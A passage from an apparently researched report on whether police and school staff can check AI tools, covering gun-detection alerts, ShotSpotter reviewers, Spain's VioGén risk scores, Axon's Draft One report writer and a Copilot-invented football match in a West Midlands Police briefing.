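The responding officers could also have rejected the alert. The boys say in their complaint that the officers had the picture but did not examine it before drawing their guns. After searching Allen, several officers studied the picture together and concluded that it looked more like a bag than a weapon, according to WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*. The police department said its officers had responded proportionally to the information they had at the time. This defence is reasonable for officers who had heard only about a person with a weapon, but weaker for any who had the picture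 and did not look at it.

The inspector general recommended that the school system review how many people receive alerts, use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees them in the same format, and train executive staff and police twice a year. Staff told investigators that administrators had been trained before the system went live, but the school system had no attendance records to confirm this. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the inspector general also found that the school system loses control of the notifications once police are involved. Training principals does not solve that problem unless police also have a reliable way to learn that an alert has been cancelled.

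Sending alerts to fewer people would reduce the number of outdated copies, but a principal may need to lock the doors immediately if the gun is real. The school system could instead delay other notifications until the central staff had decided. At Kenwood, this would have prevented the principal from reporting a false alert, but it would have delayed notifications by about two minutes, which could be too long during a shooting. A compromise would be to mark each alert clearly as unreviewed and have any link to it open the current status before the picture. Screenshots would not update, so staff would need to share the link instead.

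Principals also risk far more by staying quiet about a real gun, which could kill pupils, than by raising a false alarm. In this case, the boys bore most of the harm from the principal's mistake, and the complaint says she and the school's police officer exchanged joking text messages about the chips afterward. Punishing principals for honest false alarms could discourage them from reporting real guns, so it makes more sense to give them a quick way to check whether an alert is real.

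### Reviewers who listen for gunfire

Gunshot-detection companies also employ people to review alerts. With ShotSpotter, the best-known American system, microphones pick up a loud bang, software estimates where it came from and classifies it, and an employee listens before the company alerts police. The employee can reject a supposed gunshot as a firework, or alert police to a sound the software had dismissed.

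The power to upgrade a sound was at issue in the case of Michael Williams, whom Chicago police arrested over a fatal shooting in his car in May 2020. The software first classified the sound as a firework, and an employee changed the label to gunshot, according to the Associated Press's *How AI-powered tech landed man in jail with scant evidence* (2021). Williams said that someone outside the car had fired. He spent almost a year in jail before prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence. The employee may well have been right, since someone had been shot, but the label could not show who had fired.

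Police often find little at the scene even when a human reviewer has approved the alert. Chicago's inspector general examined 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 and found that police recorded evidence of a gun crime after 9.1% of them. The other 90.9% may still have been real gunfire, because a gunman can fire and leave before police arrive, so reviewers often cannot learn whether they were right. A reviewer who rejects real gunfire may not find out either, unless a witness calls or a victim turns up.

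An officer who arrives after the bang can't hear it, so a reviewer's mistake is harder to correct than a wrong license plate match. Police should receive the recording, the software's first classification and any change the reviewer made. If they receive only the final label, they can't tell whether the reviewer and the software disagreed.

### Does a vendor's employee count as the human check?

A company's reviewer can verify an alert, but that does not replace a decision by the police or school. Vendors still promote their reviewers as a central safeguard. ZeroEyes (2026), another gun-detection company, advertises checks by military and police veterans and says alerts can reach police and schools three to five seconds after detection. Omnilert has advertised that its staff can verify a gun in as little as three seconds and, two seconds later, trigger a response that can include dispatching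 police and locking doors. If a customer chose automatic dispatch, school staff would have almost no chance to reject an alert before police were dispatched.

Company reviewers can prevent much harm because they see the picture before anyone else. Maryland's inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged in Baltimore County. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of the alerts the company forwarded over two years required police notification. So for every 10,000 objects the software flagged, about 400 alerts reached the school system and fewer than four required police notification.

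The boys' complaint uses the last figure to claim that more than 99% of alerts were false. Matthews points out that this is an overstatement, because some alerts involved replica guns or other objects that deserved a closer look. Still, school staff had to stop nearly all the forwarded alerts from becoming police calls. According to the complaint, the software gave a 90% probability that Allen had a gun. Nobody should have understood that as a nine-in-ten chance unless alerts with such high scores were far more reliable than the rest.

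A company reviewer has seconds to judge a picture, and she also lacks information that people at the school may have, such as that the drama club is rehearsing with a plastic pistol or that the coach has just handed out crisps. The school's safety staff can seek corroboration by phoning someone in the building.

Commercial pressure may also affect the reviewer's judgement. A student injured by a gunman at a Nashville school in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its system failed to detect the gun. Omnilert said after the Kenwood incident that missing a real gun is "the worst possible outcome", so its reviewers have a reason to forward doubtful pictures. Customers who grow tired of false alarms create some pressure to reject them, and the Kenwood lawsuit may add to it.

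American police officers need reasonable suspicion to stop someone, and they cannot leave that judgment to the vendor. A vendor's alert can contribute to reasonable suspicion, much like a call from a witness who has seen one photograph, but officers have to consider what else they know. They also need to know if the alert is later canceled. Omnilert said after the lawsuit that "a canceled alert must stay canceled", but its employees could not ensure this at Kenwood because the screenshot had already left their system and they had no authority over the officers who received it.

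## Do officers overrule risk scores and crime predictions?

Officers can check a gun alert by looking at what the person is holding, but when software forecasts that a man will attack his former partner again, they have nothing to look at yet. They can overrule the forecast, but they may seldom do so. Spanish police, who have used risk scores for domestic violence since 2007, accept them about 95% of the time. In an experiment, however, Dutch officers trusted software less when it contradicted their experience.

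### Why an override is a second forecast

Suppose Ana tells police that her former partner hit her, and the software rates the risk of another attack as low. An officer who raises the rating to high is replacing the software's forecast with her own. She can't point to an error in the rating, as an examiner can when Carter's ears differ from the robber's.

Only the results of many cases can show whether risk scores are accurate, or whether officers improve them. If 14 of every 100 women with a low score suffer another attack, an attack on Ana does not prove that her score was wrong. A year without an attack would not prove that an officer was wrong to raise her score either, since police protection may have prevented one. The Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020), a manual for Spanish police, describes the assessment as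 a judgement of probability for a set period, which never proves the reported facts.

### Dutch officers and the escape routes

In *'Just like I thought'* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested how 124 Dutch police officers responded to a mock prediction system. Each officer read up to three short cases online: a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. The system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one of two places to intercept them. The officer then chose between the two.

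In the two-by-two experiment, the recommendation either matched or contradicted what police would normally expect, and it came with or without a short explanation. In the robbery, for example, officers had told the researchers beforehand that such robbers almost always escape by motorway, so a place near the motorway matched police experience and the other place contradicted it. Officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7.

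| Recommendation | Average trust, no explanation | Average trust, with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted police experience | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Matched police experience | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted matching advice about 0.4 points more. Explanations had no statistically significant effect on trust, although 294 responses may be too few to detect a small effect.

Selten and his colleagues found that officers trusted advice more when it matched what they already thought, and that officers who trusted the advice more were more likely to follow it. They conclude that officers follow advice that confirms their views, but they did not directly test whether officers followed matching advice more often, so their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence about trust. In their simpler regression, raising trust from the average for contradictory advice to the average for matching advice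 increases the predicted share of officers who follow it only from about 57% to 59%. Agreement may also affect choices in ways that the trust ratings don't capture. Another group of officers chose without any advice, and comparing the groups could have shown how many officers the software swayed, but the researchers left that group out because it did not help test their hypotheses.

The experiment also can't show whether officers correct a system's mistakes. The offenders were fictional, so neither place was the right answer.

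### Explanations that raised trust without improving choices

Mehrotra, Gadiraju and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, did assign right and wrong answers. They tested 12 retired Dutch officers and 180 members of the public. In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes, picked a place for police to patrol, saw an AI assistant's pick and then made a final choice. Depending on the group, the assistant gave no explanation, a written one, a visual one or both. The explanations included the assistant's confidence and the weight of each factor.

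No type of explanation helped people judge when to rely on the assistant. The researchers designed the rounds so that the assistant was right in four and the notes were right in five. The retired officers averaged four correct answers, no better than if they had copied the assistant every time, and the public averaged three. Because the researchers invented the right answers, these scores are a poor measure of anyone's ability to predict crime.

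Retired officers who received both written and visual explanations rated their trust in the assistant at 61 on average, on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the others. But with 12 officers divided among four groups, one or two people could account for the difference, and the larger study of the public found no such effect. If explanations do raise trust without improving choices, officers could find it harder to reject a wrong score.

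### Civil servants and the teacher with the lowest score

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, asked people in the Netherlands to decide which of three teachers should lose her job. Each teacher had a score from 1 to 10 and a short written evaluation, but the teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation. Half the participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half read that human experts had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

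| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the experts' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Most people rejected the score whatever its source. The civil servants, who came from several branches of government including the police, rejected the algorithm's score more often than the experts'. They answered in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which tax officials relied on a discriminatory algorithm to look for benefit fraud. The scandal may have made them unusually suspicious.

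The researchers also tested whether people accept a score more readily when it fits a stereotype. In the second group of citizens, 12.3% followed the lowest score when the teacher who received it had a Moroccan surname, compared with 8.6% when she had a Dutch one, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Civil servants showed the reverse pattern, with 5.0% following the score for a Moroccan surname and 8.3% for a Dutch one. The citizens' result, if it is real, matters for policing because officers who share a system's bias would be the least likely to correct it.

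### Which bias fits the results?

Selten and colleagues interpret their results as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The trust ratings fit that interpretation, but they also fit officers using sound judgement. An officer who knows that cash-machine robbers usually take the motorway has a reason to doubt advice to wait elsewhere. Researchers would need to know how often the officers and the software were right before calling that doubt a bias.

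The experiments found little sign of automation bias, but they tested for only part of it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes a weak form, in which people follow the machine without looking at available evidence against it, from a strong form, in which they see that evidence and follow the machine anyway. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc printed the contrary evaluation beside the score, so participants did not have to look for it. An officer assessing Ana might have to ring her sister to learn that Ana's former partner still has a key, and may never make that call if the score is low.

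Experience with a system may also affect whether officers overrule it. Selten and colleagues note that automation bias occurs mainly where people have long used highly reliable systems, whereas the officers in their study saw a mock system. In an aviation experiment described by Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of pilots shut down the engine that was not on fire when an automated checklist wrongly indicated it, compared with 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist.

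An agency's rules also affect how freely officers disagree with a system's predictions. Selten and colleagues cite research in which Dutch police treated a crime-prediction system as a "helping hand", while German police could not depart as easily from a similar one.

### VioGén: how Spain scores the risk to a woman

Spanish police use VioGén to assess women who report violence by a partner or former partner. By January 2025 they had made more than 7.1 million assessments of over 831,500 women, according to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the interior ministry's rules for the current version of VioGén.

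An officer gathers information from sources such as the woman, the man, witnesses and documents, then completes a form. The victim isn't allowed to complete it herself. The questions cover matters such as weapons, money problems and controlling behaviour, according to Spain in English's *Spain overhauls 'VioGén' programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* (2025). A formula uses the answers to assign one of four risk levels: low, medium, high or extreme. It doesn't use machine learning, and its cut-off points don't change as cases accumulate. Police repeat the assessment periodically with a second form.

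The level determines how much protection the woman receives. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes an earlier version, under which police occasionally checked on women with the lowest scores. For women with the highest scores, they could provide an alarm button, track the man's movements or guard the house. AlgorithmWatch could not obtain the exact formula. An officer who doesn't know the formula can't work out which answer made Ana's score low, or whether changing a "don't know" would raise it.

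Under the 2025 rules, officers may modify the result when they have information that justifies it, and the final decision is theirs whether or not they agree with the system. The wording does not limit them to raising the risk level, which is the only change that The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) mentions. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case in which the system rated a woman's risk as low and officers lowered it to "no apreciado" (no risk detected) without making further enquiries. In 2020 Spain's National Court held the interior ministry responsible for failing to protect her adequately.

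That override made the result worse, so a force should not assume that more overrides mean better oversight. Raising Ana's level unnecessarily takes up police time, but lowering it wrongly could lead to her death. It would therefore make sense to let one officer raise the level but require new evidence and a supervisor's approval to lower it.

### What a 95% acceptance rate can tell us

Officers accept VioGén's scores about 95% of the time, according to officials quoted in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. The Markup cites the same figure from a report by Eticas, an algorithm auditor that had only limited data. Both accounts predate the rules now in force.

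Whether the 5% override rate reflects automation bias, as it appears to, depends on how often officers disagree with the score. If they privately disagree with 6% of scores, they change five of every six disputed scores. If they disagree with 30%, they change only one in six. Nobody can tell which is closer to the truth without knowing what officers thought before they saw the score.

Officers also agree with the score in some cases because they supply the answers that produce it. An officer who thinks Ana is in danger could answer doubtful questions in a way that raises the score, and this would not be counted as an override in the statistics.

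### What the current version changed

Police began using VioGén-2 in October 2024, according to the Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025), and the new rules took effect the following summer. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the government announced the overhaul after questions about the system's effectiveness. The interior ministry called it a scheduled update.

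The new rules abolish the "no apreciado" level, partly because some women in that category later suffered serious attacks. Officers can therefore no longer rate a woman's risk below "low", as they did in the National Court case. But the change will not protect women unless police also do more for those who receive the new rating. The rules also divide the low level according to whether a court has protective measures in force.

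Officers must also try to check the answers against several sources and mark as few as possible "don't know". They must complete the assessment before the woman leaves the police station. This ensures she doesn't go home without protection, but it limits the time officers have to find evidence that might justify an override.

### Do the scores identify the women in danger?

According to the ministry figures in The Star's 2024 article, about 8% of women with a negligible-risk score and 14% of those with a low score reported further harm. At least 247 women had been killed by a current or former partner after a VioGén assessment. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women had negligible or low scores.

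The meaning of that 56% depends on what share of women received such scores. If, hypothetically, 80% did, the other 20% would account for 44% of the killings. Their rate of being killed would be about three times as high, so the score would have separated the groups to some extent. Women with high scores also received more protection, which may have prevented some deaths and made the score look less accurate than it was.

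Counts of repeat attacks also omit attacks that women don't report. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues suggest that women born outside Spain may return to the police less often after a first complaint, which would lead the system to underestimate their risk. In killings from 2015 to 2021, they found five times as many victims with an earlier complaint among women born abroad as among women born in Spain. This gives officers a reason to question a low score for a woman born abroad who has made only one complaint.

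Individual deaths are harder to interpret. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes a woman who died in a fire at her home. Police arrested her former partner. A medium score still meant she was at some risk, so it is more useful to ask whether police had information that should have led them to raise the score.

### Durham's HART and the opposite danger

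Durham Constabulary in north-east England began using the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) in 2017 to help custody officers decide what to do with people under arrest. Unlike VioGén, HART used machine learning. It rated a person's risk of reoffending over two years as low, moderate or high, and a moderate score could make someone eligible for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. Durham stopped using it in 2020.

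A VioGén score is most likely to harm the person assessed when it is too low. With HART, an arrested person could lose the chance to avoid prosecution if the score was too high, while a score that was too low could put the public at risk. A rule that made scores easy to raise and hard to lower would therefore suit people assessed with VioGén better than people assessed with HART.

### Making the officer think first

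Officers could record their own judgement before they see the risk score, as with face matching. In Spain, this would show how much of the 95% acceptance rate comes from officers agreeing with the score rather than deferring to it.

Recording a judgement first could also make confirmation bias worse. An officer who has written "low" may defend that answer against a correct score of "high", particularly if Selten and colleagues are right that officers are less likely to follow advice that contradicts their judgement. Asking officers on the form for the strongest evidence against their first answer could reduce this risk.

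Requiring reasons has a similar drawback. If officers must explain only their overrides, accepting the score becomes the quickest way to finish the form. Asking for reasons whenever an officer's first judgement differs from the score, whichever one the officer finally chooses, would remove that incentive. It would also give supervisors an explanation to review, which is more useful than a ticked box.

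Software can also prompt people to reconsider their decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss such "reflection machines", along with "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a recommendation. For Ana, the screen might highlight that the officer marked "don't know" for access to weapons and prompt the officer to consider who could answer. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest a related approach, in which software helps people test competing hypotheses instead of recommending an answer.

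Outside policing, Buçinca and colleagues found in a 2021 experiment, which Mehrotra and colleagues cite, that making people think before they accepted a system's advice could reduce overreliance on it. In the study with the retired Dutch officers, every participant had to choose a place before seeing the assistant's pick, so there was no comparison group to test whether choosing first helped.

None of the police experiments described here compared officers who recorded a judgement first with officers who saw the advice immediately. VioGén would be a practical place to make that comparison, because officers already complete a form before the score appears. The ministry could add one question to the form at randomly chosen police stations, asking for the officer's own judgement of the risk. It could then compare those stations with the others on how often officers changed the score and what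 evidence they gave.

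## How can an officer verify a report or intelligence summary written by AI?

An AI-written report is easier to check than a risk score, because the events in it have already happened and a body camera has often recorded them. An officer can play the recording and compare it with the text. An intelligence summary may have no recording to compare it with, so someone has to trace each claim to its source. Either check takes up time that police hope to save by using the software. In 2025, West Midlands Police passed a public safety body a claim about a football match that had never taken place. The claim came from Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and staff had failed to trace it to a source.

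### From body camera to first draft

The best-documented report-writing tool is Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon. Resch's *Generative Suspicion* explains how it works, drawing on research by the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson. After an incident, software converts the camera's audio to text. The officer selects one of 12 crime categories, the severity of the crime and whether there was an arrest. A version of ChatGPT then turns the transcript into a narrative that reads like an ordinary police report. The officer edits it, signs an acknowledgement and copies the text into the official report.

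Draft One uses only the audio, not the video, according to EFF (2025). If an officer sees a knife on a table and nobody mentions it, the draft will not include the knife. Axon's guide therefore advises officers to "narrate out loud" and repeat what suspects tell them. This fills some gaps, but it also puts the officer's interpretation on the recording. If an officer shouts "stop resisting" at a man who is only flinching, the software cannot check those words against the video.

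Some errors start in the transcript. The ACLU (2024) cites customers who found that Draft One did worse with long interviews, pursuits, traffic accidents and background radio chatter. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* notes that transcription is also less reliable for people with accents and speakers of African American Vernacular English. The software may attribute words to the wrong person. EFF warns that it could also treat a "yeah" that only meant "I'm listening" as agreement, or even a confession.

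Other errors come from the language model, which predicts likely words and can add a detail that would fit most incidents but is false for the one being reported. In a 2025 project at Carnegie Mellon University, researchers told a model that an assault victim had not gone to a medical facility, but gave no reason. The model wrote that the victim had refused to go. A defence lawyer could use that invented refusal to argue that the injuries were minor.

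In Utah, AI software reportedly wrote a police report in which the officer turned into a frog, after a film played in the background of the recording. Anyone would catch that error, but a line from a crime film would be much harder to spot because it could pass for something the suspect had said.

### A draft that leaves out an alibi

Suppose an officer visits Carter, the candidate in the imaginary shop robbery, and the software produces this draft:

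> I spoke to Carter at his front door about the robbery. I told him to raise both hands. He did not comply and resisted when I took hold of his arm. Carter asked whether this was about the knife. I detained him for further questioning.

The draft is clear and in the right order, and nothing in it looks wrong. The recording contains the following.

| Time | What happens on the recording |
|---|---|
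| 0:10 | The officer asks where Carter was on the night of the robbery |
| 0:14 | Carter answers that he was at his sister's house and that the officer can ring her |
| 0:20 | The officer tells him to raise both hands, and Carter explains that he can't lift the left one after surgery |
| 0:27 | The officer asks for his arm, and Carter cries out in pain |
| 0:33 | A friend standing behind Carter asks whether this is about the knife |

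The software attributed the friend's question to Carter, which makes him look as if he knew about the weapon. It also left out his alibi and the surgery. Without the surgery, he seems to have refused to raise his arm, when in fact he was unable to.

An officer who rereads the draft at the end of a shift might notice the first two errors, because the words "knife" and "resisted" appear in the text and can be questioned. The omitted alibi is harder to notice because no sentence mentions the sister, so nothing prompts the officer to remember her. Automation bias could make the officer even less likely to look for what is missing.

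An officer who checks each sentence of the draft against the recording would find the wrong speaker and the misleading account of the struggle. The officer could still miss the omitted alibi, because the draft has no sentence about it between the one about the front door and the one about the hands. To catch an omission, the officer has to play the recording and check that each important statement in it appears in the draft.

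Checking an AI-written report against the whole recording can take longer than writing the report yourself. The Associated Press (2024) described an Oklahoma City sergeant who searched for suspects with his dog for nearly an hour. He would normally have spent 30 to 45 minutes writing the report, so replaying the whole recording to check the AI's draft would have taken him longer.

A force could reasonably ask for less, such as having the officer read the full transcript and play only the parts of the recording where someone gives an account of events, police use force, or the grounds for an arrest emerge. The officer would have found Carter's alibi this way if the transcript included it. But an officer who checks only the transcript may repeat its mistakes about who was speaking.

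### When the draft changes the memory

Officers also check a draft against what they remember, and reading it may change what they remember. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues showed people slides of a car accident and then asked them a question that mentioned the wrong road sign. Many later chose the sign from the question over the one they had seen. An officer who reads a fluent AI account of a confused struggle is in a similar position, though the experiment did not involve police officers or AI drafts.

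This is a problem for Draft One's acknowledgement, which asks officers to confirm that they have made the edits needed to match their recollection. If the word "resisted" has changed how the officer remembers Carter's arm, the draft will match the altered recollection. The report can also influence testimony, since officers often reread their reports before appearing in court months or years later.

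As with face matches and risk scores, officers could write or dictate a few lines of their own account before they open the draft. A supervisor or defence lawyer could then compare that account with the final report.

### Blanks, squirrels and signatures

Axon has built several prompts into Draft One to make officers read and edit the report, including blanks in square brackets. Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* includes a sample traffic-stop report with a blank for the officer's reason for giving a warning instead of a citation. This is useful because the recording may not contain the officer's reasons. But officers can simply delete the blanks, as EFF points out. The software can also only insert a blank where it recognises a gap, so it may not insert one for an alibi it has dropped.

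Draft One can also include deliberate mistakes for the officer to remove. Resch quotes one about an international spy network that turned out to be "a group of highly trained squirrels". Removing it shows that the officer looked at the page, but not that they compared the report with the recording. Someone skimming the text could notice such an obvious mistake and still miss a wrongly used word like "resisted". The Federation of American Scientists similarly argues that the planted errors are unlike those AI is likely to make, though it adds that this needs testing.

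Finally, the officer signs the report. Signing makes the officer answerable for it and may encourage care, but provides no method for checking it. The prompts can also fail. Axon told police in Frederick, Colorado, that a bug had at least three times let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread reports.

The Carnegie Mellon project provides the most direct evidence on whether officers catch such errors. Researchers gave experienced officers prewritten reports containing invented facts, omissions and events in the wrong order, and asked them to make corrections. The officers missed many problems, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife when police encountered him. They had no training in editing AI text and were doing a university exercise, so trained officers working on their own cases might do better. But the researchers had asked them to look for mistakes,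 which an officer finishing a late shift may not do.

In Axon's own study, 24 outside experts compared reports written with and without Draft One. According to the summary in Axon's *Draft One*, they rated the AI-assisted reports significantly higher for terminology and coherence, and similarly for completeness, neutrality and objectivity. These qualities matter, but none of them is factual accuracy, and the invented draft about Carter would also rate well for coherence.

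### Does it save time?

A police sergeant in Fort Collins, Colorado, said that Draft One cut the time officers spent writing reports by 82%, a figure Axon uses in its advertising. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former officer, suspected the figure was "flimsy" because it came from officers' own estimates, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*

Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, tested the claim that Draft One speeds up report writing. They randomly assigned 42 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, to use the software and 43 to write as usual, then measured the time from opening to submission for each of 755 reports. The software made no significant difference to that time. A second analysis, of 6,084 reports over a full year, gave the same result.

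Reports in Manchester had previously taken 54.6 minutes on average. An 82% saving would have cut that to about 10 minutes, and the trial would almost certainly have detected such a large change. The researchers calculated that they needed 351 reports in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-minute saving, so the trial could have missed a saving of three or four minutes. The trial also measured elapsed time, so if an officer left a report open for an hour to answer another call, that hour would count as time spent on the report.

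In a survey after the trial, 48% of the officers who had used Draft One said it saved them time, but the trial found no overall saving. This is a good reason to distrust testimonials, although some officers may have saved time while others lost it. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, also found no saving after trying the software, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

Even a small time saving might be worth the software's price. In one survey, 62% of officers spent more than two hours a day on reports. East Palo Alto in California pays about $70 a month for each camera, KQED reports, so the software might cover its price by saving each officer an hour or two a month. The city's police chief, Jeff Liu, had eight fewer officers than the 36 in his budget. He said the software would be a win if it sped up reports without making them less accurate.

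Supporters also argue that the software improves reports. The Fort Collins sergeant told Police Magazine that drafts included statements and actions that an officer writing from memory could have missed. This is plausible, because people forget things and a transcript may preserve a witness's exact words. A police force could get that benefit by giving officers the transcript and letting them write the report themselves. Officers would still do most of the writing, but they would not have a ready-made draft to approve.

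### King County's refusal

In September 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept narratives written with the help of AI. Its memo described an "otherwise excellent" report that named an officer who had not been at the scene. Resch attributes the error to Draft One.

An error like that may have no bearing on the defendant's guilt, but the officer has still certified something false. Defence lawyers could bring it up whenever that officer testifies, potentially for years. The prosecutors did not rule out changing the policy if the products improve.

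A refusal works only if prosecutors can tell which reports involved AI. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list their AI-assisted reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required officers to include a disclosure in each report, so it found more than 3,000 reports by searching for the words "draft one". Even a routine sentence at the bottom of the page can therefore help someone find the reports later.

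### Utah and California

Utah and California now require that disclosure by law. Utah's S.B. 180 took effect in May 2025, and California's SB 524 in January 2026. (Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* calls California the first state to require disclosure, but Utah was earlier.)

| What the law requires | Utah | California |
|---|---|---|
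| Disclosure in the report | Yes | Yes, naming each AI program |
| Officer's certification | That the officer reviewed the report for accuracy | That the officer reviewed it and the facts are true and correct |
| Keeping the first AI draft | No | For as long as the agency keeps the final report |
| Audit trail | No | Who used the AI, and which recordings it used |

California requires police reports written with AI to state that AI wrote them "either fully or in part". According to PolicyRisk, this disclosure can appear on each page or in the text, but according to the law firm LCW's *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025), it must appear on every page.

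Keeping the first draft matters more. Suppose Carter's lawyer plays the recording and finds that the signed report is wrong about the struggle. If the first draft also said Carter resisted, the software made the mistake and the officer missed it. If the first draft mentioned his surgery, the officer removed it. Without the draft, the lawyer cannot tell a missed error from a deliberate deletion, and an officer who lied could blame the software.

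Draft One did not keep its drafts when EFF examined it in July 2025. An Axon product manager explained that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon employee argued that officers don't have to save every version of a report they write in a word processor. EFF replied that a word-processor draft has one author, while with Draft One a company's software writes the first version and an officer changes it. Under California's rule, police cannot lawfully use a product that discards the first draft.

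The law protects officers by counting only the signed report, not the software's draft, as their statement. That is sensible, because an officer who corrects a false draft should not be questioned in court as though he had changed his story.

Neither state tells the officer to play the recording. In both, an officer could read the draft carefully and sign it in good faith without noticing that it left out Carter's alibi. California's records would make the omission easier to investigate, but only if somebody suspected it first.

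### The match that never took place

Rules about signed reports would probably not cover an intelligence briefing that several people handle. West Midlands Police prepared one before Aston Villa played the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. The city's safety advisory group had to decide whether visiting fans could attend.

The police briefing stated that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. In a letter to MPs, the chief constable traced how the claim had spread (Guildford, 2026).

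| Date in 2025 | What happened to the claim |
|---|---|
| 5 September | The force's intelligence manager searches with Copilot and emails the results to the silver commander, who is planning the operation and notes the claim in his plan |
| 17 September | The intelligence manager includes it in a briefing to senior officers |
| 23 October | It appears in the written briefing for the safety advisory group |

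Police had 48 days to catch the false claim, and a search of published match results would have exposed it. But each time someone repeated the claim, it looked more like established police intelligence. The officer who read it in the silver commander's plan had less reason to suspect a chatbot than the officer who received the original email. The claim should have carried a note such as "Copilot, unchecked" until someone confirmed the match with an independent source.

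The force had staff whose job was to validate intelligence, but *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) found that some of the briefing had not passed through the force's intelligence structure, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing it. Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, also found that confirmation bias had affected the force's assessment of Maccabi's fans.

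The false match probably did not cause the ban, because the safety group had not yet received the written briefing when it decided on 16 October to exclude Maccabi's fans. It then used the briefing to reconsider that decision. But other AI-generated material had reached the group earlier. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs, says a police letter of 10 October included questionable information about disorder in Amsterdam, some of it from an AI search. In the letter, for example, police claimed that people had been thrown into a river. Dutch police told Cooke that one person, a Maccabi supporter, had been thrown into a canal. The committee does not specify which claims in the letter came from Copilot.

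Guildford gave MPs two wrong explanations for the West Ham claim. In December he attributed it to "social media scraping", and on 6 January 2026 he said the force did not use AI and that the claim had come from a Google search. He learned about the Copilot search three days later and apologised. The Home Affairs Committee accepted that he had not intentionally misled it but criticised his lack of curiosity, because MPs had already asked him about AI in December. It also saw evidence suggesting that the use of Copilot was unauthorised.

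The force's acting chief constable then paused the use of Copilot, according to The Jewish Chronicle. In August the police-conduct watchdog, the IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating three officers, a staff member and Guildford, who had since retired. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

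### The pause on court statements

By August 2026, several forces in England and Wales had begun using commercial AI tools for court statements and other criminal justice work before anyone had fully assessed them. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements*, which relays a Financial Times report, says that Alex Murray, who heads Police.AI, a new national centre for police technology, ordered them to stop. Murray's own words were milder; he said that "we need to slow it down a bit" and that he had intervened in some cases.

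Murray also said that every force would have a policy telling staff to check everything Copilot produces. That instruction is too vague to be much protection. Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer writing in Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026), distinguishes between reading a text to see whether it looks reasonable and comparing it with the underlying evidence. A member of staff could do the first, honestly report having checked the text, and still pass on a football match that never happened. (Thorne's article itself gets the match wrong, describing it as an earlier one between Maccabi and Aston Villa.)

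An officer can't verify a claim by asking the chatbot where it came from, because the chatbot may invent the explanation too. If the chatbot supplies a link or document, the officer has to open it and find the claim there. For a court statement, the officer has to check the claim against the witness's recorded words.

Checking an AI-written report against the evidence works only if the officer doing it is honest. In June 2026, Derbyshire Police announced a criminal investigation into an officer's alleged use of AI to create evidential material (Police Professional, *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence*, 2026). By August, several rape convictions were under review because the officer, a detective, had allegedly told a chatbot to write case paperwork in ways that would influence charging decisions. Police have not charged the detective. If the allegation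 is true, the detective's signature was no safeguard, and someone else would have had to compare the paperwork with the evidence.

Police.AI is developing tools to prepare and check case files, with pilots in 2026 and a national rollout planned for 2027. These tools could find missing documents or inconsistent dates. But if the same software drafts and checks a summary, it may leave out an alibi and then fail to detect the omission, so an officer would still need to check the summary against the recording.

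## How can a police agency test whether its human check works?

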